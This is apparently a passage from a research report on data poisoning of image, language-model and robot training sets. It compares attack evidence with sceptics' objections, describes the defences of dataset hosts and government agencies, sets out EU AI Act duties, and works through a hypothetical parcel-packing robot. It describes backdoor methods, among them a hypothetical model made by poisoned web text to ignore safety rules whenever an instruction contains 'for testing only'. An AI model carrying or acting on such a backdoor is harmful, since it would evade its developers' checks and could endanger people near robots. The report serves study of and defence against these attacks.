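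The mismatch is probably larger than the table suggests, because a developer who takes 30% of a dataset from the web doesn't give any one attacker control of that whole 30%. In every dataset that Carlini and his colleagues examined, $1,000 worth of expired domains gave control of less than 1% of the images. But the comparison leaves out employees and labelling firms, who can alter data that never came from a public source.

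Much of the robot research has the same problem, since several attacks poisoned 10–20% of the demonstrations. The lane-detection attack and the Lego experiment needed about 1% or less, which fits the practitioners' answers better, so the criticism applies to particular experiments and not to poisoning as a whole.

In the 2024 study, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from third parties, and only about a quarter said they never used such models. An attacker could also target these companies by poisoning a popular public model, which wouldn't require access to their data. Organisations with more experience of AI tended to use less public data, though the correlation was weak.

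### Whether attackers can get poison in

Nicholas Carlini, who believes poisoning is practical, made the best-known complaint about the lack of real attacks. In slides for a talk on his work with colleagues, Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, observed that there were about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning but "almost no 'real' attacks". Adversarial machine learning covers every kind of attack on machine-learning systems, so the remark wasn't specifically about poisoning. He explained that researchers often study what an attack could do without asking whether anybody could carry it out.

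He then presented the purchase of expired domains as a practical attack. He told the audience that anyone who had downloaded one of the affected datasets in the previous six months had trusted him not to poison it. His case for the risk depends on measured access to data rather than past attacks, so the lack of known cases doesn't contradict it.

Bühler and Schutera make a similar argument about open-source robotics, but without comparable evidence on access.

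He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that most papers on poisoning language models don't justify the assumption that an attacker can alter the data. Companies keep many datasets private. For later training stages, developers often produce the examples themselves or supervise the people who do. Users who fine-tune a model on a small dataset usually collect it themselves and can inspect it more easily than a large one.

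This last point also applies well to robots, because a laboratory that records 50 demonstrations of its own task can watch them all. It is less convincing for the earlier stage, when someone trains a general robot model on thousands of recordings from other people. He and colleagues also accept that developers of large language models take much of their initial training data from the web. Their argument relies on the cleaning that follows, so their disagreement with Carlini is partly about whether cleaning removes poison, and less about whether poison can reach the dataset.

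They still want research on poisoning to continue, but with more realistic attacks, and they name web crawling as one of the weaknesses worth testing. They also see poisoning as a research tool. By changing a few training examples in a controlled way, a researcher can learn how data affects a model's behaviour, or plant a hidden mark that later identifies a stolen model. So a researcher can doubt that poisoning is a serious threat and still think it is well worth studying.

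### Whether poison survives

Sceptics also argue that later stages of development remove or weaken the poison. He and colleagues point out that developers filter web text for safety and quality, then train the model further on examples of good answers. An attacker who poisoned an early stage can't control these later ones. Souly and colleagues, whose results with 250 documents are among the strongest for the opposing side, think attacks may be easier than people expected. But they acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate one that survives realistic later training.

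Quality filters may still miss deliberate poison, because an attacker can write well and take good photographs. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They say the attack works even if the defender knows exactly how the poison was made. This is strong evidence against relying on data cleaning alone, but paraphrasing is a defence for text, and the result may not carry over to images or robot actions.

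The argument that later training dilutes poison is also weaker for many vision systems. He and colleagues themselves write that traditional models, which developers often train once and then test, preserve the effects of poison better than language models do. A lane detector trained directly on a labelled dataset is one example. A vision-language-action model is closer to a language model, because its developer usually starts from a model trained on web data and adds at least one more stage of training. If dilution works as the sceptics expect, it should protect the vision-language-action model better than the lane detector.

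Research on federated learning gives some idea of how much unrealistic tests can exaggerate the risk. In this method, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-tested published attacks under more practical conditions. Several attacks that had seemed consistently strong either lost their effect or noticeably damaged the model's normal performance, and the results varied more between datasets.

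One unrealistic assumption concerned how often the attacker takes part. Suppose the server picks 10 of 100 devices at random in each round. To be 99% sure that at least four of the ten are malicious, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100. Some attacks also need the same device to take part in several consecutive rounds. For five rounds in a row, the probability is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

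or one in 100,000. These figures don't apply to a shared dataset, where a poisoned file stays in place and training returns to it repeatedly. But they show how an assumption that looks like a minor detail of the experiment can supply most of the attacker's success.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, criticise most papers on attacks against a single chosen input for reporting only an average over random targets, which hides how difficult some targets are. A 50% average could mean that every photograph has an even chance of being misread, or that half are easy targets and the other half are practically safe. An attacker who only wants to embarrass a company could choose an easy photograph, but one who wants to get a particular person past a face scanner has to attack that person's face, however difficult it is. Xu and colleagues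 argue that researchers should test the hardest targets, and that defenders can use the same analysis to find and protect the easiest ones.

For robots, neither side has a realistic test of whether poison in a large mixed dataset would survive later training, so neither the sceptics, who say it would disappear, nor their opponents can show that they are right.

### Whether attackers have easier options

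Practitioners more often object that criminals have better options than data poisoning. One participant in the survey of 139 wrote that traditional attacks on computers also work against AI systems and still seemed to be the most common. In their later study, Grosse and colleagues wrote that an attacker will act only if the benefit exceeds the cost, and that a company will pay for a defence only if it costs less than the expected damage.

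People who consider poisoning practical can reply that it can be cheap. A poisoned dataset can also affect every developer who downloads it, while a stolen password usually gives access to only one company's systems. But an attacker can use the password the same day, whereas a poisoner has to wait until someone trains a useful model on the data.

This argument is about priority and does not contradict the technical evidence. It is stronger for criminals who want money quickly, since they have little reason to poison a robot dataset. It is weaker for insiders with a grievance, like the labellers in the survey, who already have access and may not care about profit.

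### Attitudes in robot learning

In their papers, security researchers usually assume an attacker and work out what that attacker could do. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) assumes a malicious company that supplies recordings of people steering robots. The recordings look safe, and a robot trained directly on them would behave safely. They become dangerous when the developer uses them to train a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, and then adds its predictions to the training data. The supplier designs the recordings so that the harmful behaviour, or a false picture of how objects move, appears only in these predictions.

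The paper argues that world models make poisoning both easier to carry out and harder to detect. If the attack works as described, a reviewer who watched every original recording would find nothing wrong, and the data would probably also pass checks that compare the robot's commands with its movements. The attacker still needs a customer who generates data with a world model. That is a fairly specific assumption, but a more natural one than assuming that a stranger controls 20% of a laboratory's demonstrations.

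Roboticists who write about safety mention poisoning as one risk among many. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) divide the risks of general-purpose robots into hazards that depend on the situation, behaviour that conflicts with human values, and deliberate attacks. They include poisoning among the deliberate attacks, but describe misuse of the robot's normal abilities as the most immediate threat in that category. Someone can misuse a robot in this way by telling it to do something harmful, without corrupting its training data.

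They do take the possibility of poisoning seriously. They note that a malicious data collector could poison the recordings, and warn that a robot could inherit a backdoor from the language or vision model its developer built it on. In their hypothetical example, poisoned web text has taught the original model to ignore safety rules whenever an instruction contains the phrase "for testing only", and the robot does the same. Roboticists wouldn't find such a backdoor by checking their own recordings, and they often can't see what data went into the original model.

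Sinha and colleagues discuss honest mistakes alongside malice. They worry, for example, that collectors may produce as many recordings as possible even if quality suffers. The SmolVLA paper likewise criticizes volunteers' data for carelessness. This emphasis is sensible because accidental errors are common and nobody has confirmed an attack on a robot dataset. But a developer checking for careless work will look for blurred video and bad descriptions, which a careful attacker would avoid.

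One of their recommendations is to include failures and dangerous events in datasets, because a robot trained only on successes may not respond properly when something goes wrong. This could make poisoned data harder to find. An episode in which the gripper drops a cup looks suspicious among successful demonstrations, but normal in a dataset that deliberately includes failures. Developers could reduce this problem by labelling every failure and recording who supplied it.

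Others see a gap in the research. *Securing the Future* (2024), a paper on privacy and security in robotics, lists detecting anomalies in robot training data as an open question. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes data poisoning of robots and software agents as "underexplored". It gives the example of a robot trained to do something bad when it receives a special signal, and calls for shared benchmarks and simulators. That description is less accurate now, because most of the robot backdoors described above have appeared since 2025 and *AttackVLA* offers a common test framework.

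These documents don't show what roboticists in general think. They were written by people who chose to write about safety or security, and who have probably thought about poisoning more than a typical roboticist has. It would be more informative to ask the people who assemble large robot datasets whether they have ever rejected a contribution because they suspected malice, and how they would recognise a malicious contribution.

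### Why a count of papers doesn't measure concern

Carlini's figure of 6,000 papers may overstate how worried researchers are about attacks, because people publish papers for many reasons. A new attack on a standard dataset of small images is easy to test and gives a clear result. Failed attacks are harder to publish, and researchers who think the threat is negligible usually work on something else. The literature therefore contains a higher proportion of successful attacks than a fair sample of attempts would, and few statements from people who aren't worried.

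Counting papers on poisoning would overstate researchers' alarm, because many of them aren't mainly about a threat. *Unlearnable Examples* alters pictures to protect their owners, and *State Backdoor* also offers its method as a way to prove that somebody trained on a dataset. He et al. want to use poisoning to study how models learn.

The number of papers on each type of attack also doesn't match how relevant practitioners rated it. The comparison in the 2024 study included 32 papers on backdoors and 17 on general poisoning, but the 139 people in the earlier survey rated general poisoning as more relevant. Backdoors may make more interesting research, because the attacker has to change one behaviour and preserve all the others.

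How much people would give up to prevent poisoning is a better measure of their concern than papers or ratings. Kakkad and colleagues questioned 12 professionals. Most expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy, and they rated accuracy the most important technical factor in deciding whether to adopt such measures. A developer who calls poisoning "very relevant" but won't accept any loss of accuracy to prevent it is less concerned than the rating suggests.

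## What dataset maintainers, developers and regulators do about the risk

Precautions against poisoning cost money, take time or reduce accuracy, so organisations' actions are better evidence of their concern than their survey answers. By October 2026, government agencies had published detailed advice on poisoned data, but following it is voluntary. The European Union has a law that explicitly covers data poisoning, but that part doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Outsiders can check some of what dataset hosts do and very little of what developers do.

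### Dataset hosts

Hugging Face hosts both the Re-LAION lists and the LeRobot community's recordings, so its rules affect both image and robot data. Its automatic checks look mainly for harmful code. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, the company scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository. Users see a warning on flagged files, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove them. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes two more scanners, one for leaked passwords and access keys and one for malicious code in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened. Cisco, the networking company, has since announced that it will scan every public file uploaded to the site with an updated malware detector.

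Outsiders can confirm that files are scanned for malware, because the results appear next to each file. But the scan offers almost no protection against data poisoning, which adds no malicious code. The three edited Lego episodes would presumably pass it, as would recordings of an arm moving the wrong box.

Contributors can also sign their changes with a cryptographic key. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page explains that a signature guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe. A signature is useful if it belongs to a laboratory the developer already trusts, but one from a new account shows only that the same person made all the changes.

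Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists two-factor login and detailed access controls among its security features. These protect contributors' accounts from thieves, who could poison datasets that many people already use, but they don't stop a dishonest contributor from uploading poisoned data.

Developers can protect themselves against later changes to a dataset by recording its exact version and downloading that version every time. Hugging Face makes this possible because it stores each change as a separate commit. If a trained robot misbehaves, developers can also use the record to identify which data to investigate. Recording the version doesn't help if that version was already poisoned.

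Withdrawing bad data is harder than blocking it. When LAION withdrew LAION-5B over illegal images, it couldn't recall the copies people had already made. Poisoned robot data would also be harder to recognise than illegal images, so a few slightly wrong movements may never prompt a complaint.

### Developers

Some large AI developers have helped study poisoning. Researchers at Anthropic worked with the UK AI Security Institute on the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and Carlini was at Google DeepMind when he presented the expired-domain attack. These companies presumably consider the threat worth understanding, but the papers don't show whether they screen the data for their own products.

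In robotics, ordinary quality control may sometimes remove poison by accident. Before training SmolVLA, Shukor and colleagues used a vision-language model to rewrite many of the volunteers' vague task descriptions. They did this to improve the data, but the rewriting would probably also remove a nonsense trigger word such as "!Imperio". It wouldn't affect a trigger in the images or in the arm's starting position.

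A company's silence about poisoning isn't evidence that it does nothing about it. A detailed description of a filter could help an attacker get past it, and a carmaker may regard its labelling checks as a trade secret. A company's general statement that it filters its data is only weak evidence that it guards against poisoning, since the filter may look only for blurred pictures or offensive text.

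A test with deliberately poisoned data would be more convincing. One team could hide 20 poisoned episodes in a training set of 20,000, and another could run the company's usual checks without knowing which episodes they were. The company could then publish how many the checks caught and whether the trigger worked on the finished robot, without revealing how the checks work.

### Official advice

Two US government documents from the spring of 2025 give different impressions of the risk. In its March taxonomy, NIST writes that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. In May, the National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies describe split-view poisoning and frontrunning as "reasonably straightforward"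 and as viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data.

NIST's remark and the joint guidance can both be right, because the remark applies to a company that trains on private recordings, while the guidance is about public lists of links and Wikipedia snapshots. NIST also acknowledges that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

NIST's examples of real attacks are the attack on Tay, the VirusTotal incident and a campaign against Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to train it to let malicious messages through. NIST doesn't report how well the Gmail campaign worked. According to NIST, all three systems kept learning after release from material that outsiders sent them. A robot company that regularly retrained its model on recordings from customers' machines would be exposed in the same way, even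 if it had collected the original data itself.

Neither document is binding. NIST calls its taxonomy voluntary guidance. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) merely encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the joint guidance. Still, an engineer could act on much of it. The agencies recommend, for example, that an organisation should:

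- check the hash of each downloaded file and discard any file that doesn't match;
- sign the dataset on arrival and keep it in a database where people can add entries but not rewrite old ones;
- make everyone who changes the data sign the change;
- save a cropped or resized picture as a new entry, with a note of what changed;
- verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run for an audit if the check fails;
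- screen the data for anomalies before every round of training or fine-tuning.

Most of these steps protect data after it reaches the organisation. They would make it difficult for a disgruntled employee to alter a label without leaving a trace, and would also help after an attack. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Investigators can then look up who supplied those examples, if the company kept the records.

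The joint guidance is less convincing on how to recognise poison. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, partly by making slightly altered copies of existing examples. But a developer who doesn't know which images are poisoned will copy those too, and copying every image equally leaves the poisoned share unchanged. Random crops and flips can still disrupt a fragile pixel pattern, as they did with gradient matching. Adding clean data may achieve less, because in the language-model experiments later that year, the success of attacks depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share.

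The agencies also offer a rule for telling poisoning apart from data drift, in which a model gets worse because the world has changed since its training. They write that a gradual decline suggests drift and an abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule might catch an attempt to ruin a model's general performance, but it would miss a successful backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

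The agencies say customers should strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate for a dataset with an undiscovered backdoor. The agencies ask more of developers of large general models, who should provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. They also admit that prescribing precise filtering methods is currently impractical. They say organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data should avoid it for now.

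MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes attacks and links them to possible countermeasures. In the July 2026 version, MITRE rates training data poisoning "Realized", its maturity rating for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. It rates poisoning a model's weights only "Demonstrated". The rating for data poisoning presumably rests on cases such as Tay and VirusTotal, where it isn't certain that training caused the problem, so the rating shouldn't count as separate evidence that attackers have poisoned image or robot datasets.

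The countermeasures in ATLAS are sensible but general. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue, lists four for data poisoning: keep an inventory of an AI system's components, record where datasets came from, clean the training data, and limit what the organisation publishes about its models and data. CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, a copy from 2024, also includes allowing only approved users to access training data. The advice about publishing less would suit a carmaker, but a project such as LeRobot can't follow it because it exists to share recordings.

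D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, doesn't give engineers more detail. It links attacks to defences through the files and systems that both involve, but its *Poison Training Data* entry doesn't define any of these files or systems yet. NIST notes that most technical defences were designed for older image classifiers and fixed triggers, and it calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem".

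### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes part of this advice a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, a category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning. The requirement also covers attacks on pre-trained components, which the Act calls model poisoning. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model for such a system must therefore consider that model's history as well as its own data.

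Article 15 only requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. It doesn't set a required test, a maximum attack success rate or a list of acceptable defences. It probably covers sabotage by a labeller who has permission to edit the data, but a company could argue otherwise. The paragraph on poisoning opens by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't obviously describe such a labeller, although the sentence on poisoning itself doesn't have that limit.

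Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules partly because of this. Those rules had been due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The amendment keeps Article 15's wording but changes when the article applies and what it applies to.

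| System | How the duty on poisoning applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as remote face recognition | Directly, through Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Directly, unless equivalent product rules replace it | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery, including robot arms | Through requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
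| High-risk AI in cars and aircraft | The Commission must take Article 15 into account when it writes certain further rules | No single date |

The amendment moved machinery out of the second group, so Article 15 no longer applies directly to a robot arm, even a high-risk one. Instead, the European Commission has to add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and give a consistent level of protection. On paper, robot makers will have to deal with poisoning from the same date as medical device makers, but how specific that duty will be depends on wording the Commission has yet to settle.

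Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't bind carmakers directly, so any duty they have to protect training data has to come from vehicle rules. The Act requires the Commission to consider the high-risk requirements when it adopts certain rules under existing vehicle law.

Even for the kinds of system Article 15 covers, a company that lawfully sells the first unit before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A face-recognition system that went on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. Whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change could matter a great deal, because that is when new poisoned data would enter the system.

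High-risk systems that fall under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital components, can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying certain conditions in that law. This avoids two overlapping assessments, but an assessor may then approach poisoning through a law written for digital products in general.

The maker of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or component must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. This could help a company find out what data a purchased model was trained on. But the rule exempts people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. If the rule covers datasets at all, volunteers who share robot recordings would probably be exempt.

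### A company that trains an arm on public episodes

Suppose a small company in Germany builds a robot arm that packs parcels next to human workers. The company downloads SmolVLA, fine-tunes it on 2,000 public episodes from 40 accounts, and starts selling the arm in spring 2027.

The Machinery Regulation will already apply by then, since it starts on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, but its essential health and safety requirements apply in full. The company therefore has to make the arm safe without an agreed machinery standard for checking 2,000 recordings by strangers.

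From August 2028, new versions of the arm may also have to meet the requirements that reflect Article 15, depending on whether the model counts as high-risk. To count, the model must be a safety component, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. Safety components include AI whose failure would endanger people, but not AI used solely for automation or convenience. A model that moves a heavy arm beside workers would probably qualify as a safety component, while the same model in a toy-sized arm behind a screen probably wouldn't. The same poisoned episodes could therefore create a legal problem for only some manufacturers.

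The company can't expect much help from its suppliers. The duty to make written agreements isn't among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The company could still ask the model's publisher for assurances about its training data, as the joint guidance recommends, but the publisher could refuse.

The company could record the version and hash of each dataset, sign its own copy, and list which account supplied each episode. It could also run simple checks for frozen video and for joint readings that don't follow the commands. At 15 seconds each, the 2,000 episodes come to a little over eight hours of video, so one employee could watch them all in about a day. Watching them would probably catch a frozen arm or a robot moving the wrong object, but not a drift of a few millimetres per second.

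For web data, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This doesn't transfer well to robots because each episode is a unique recording. The nearest equivalent would be to limit how much each account can contribute. But if 40 accounts contributed equally to a dataset of 2,000 episodes, each would still supply 50, or 2.5% of the data. In the Lego experiment, 3 poisoned episodes in 323 (0.93%) were enough to disable the arm.

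To keep every account below that share, the company would need at least 108 equal contributors. An attacker could get around the limit by opening several accounts. The limit also wouldn't help if an attack needs only a fixed number of episodes. It is easy to implement, but it would work best alongside a check that different accounts belong to different people.

Even a company that did all this could miss poisoned data, because none of these rules or services requires anyone to check that the recorded movements match the instruction. The company's own reviewer might spot an obviously wrong movement, but the company doesn't have to employ a reviewer. The data used to train the downloaded model is even harder to check, because the company would have to rely on whatever checks the model's developer made. A customer who tries the arm before buying it will probably see it pack parcels correctly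 even if it has a backdoor.
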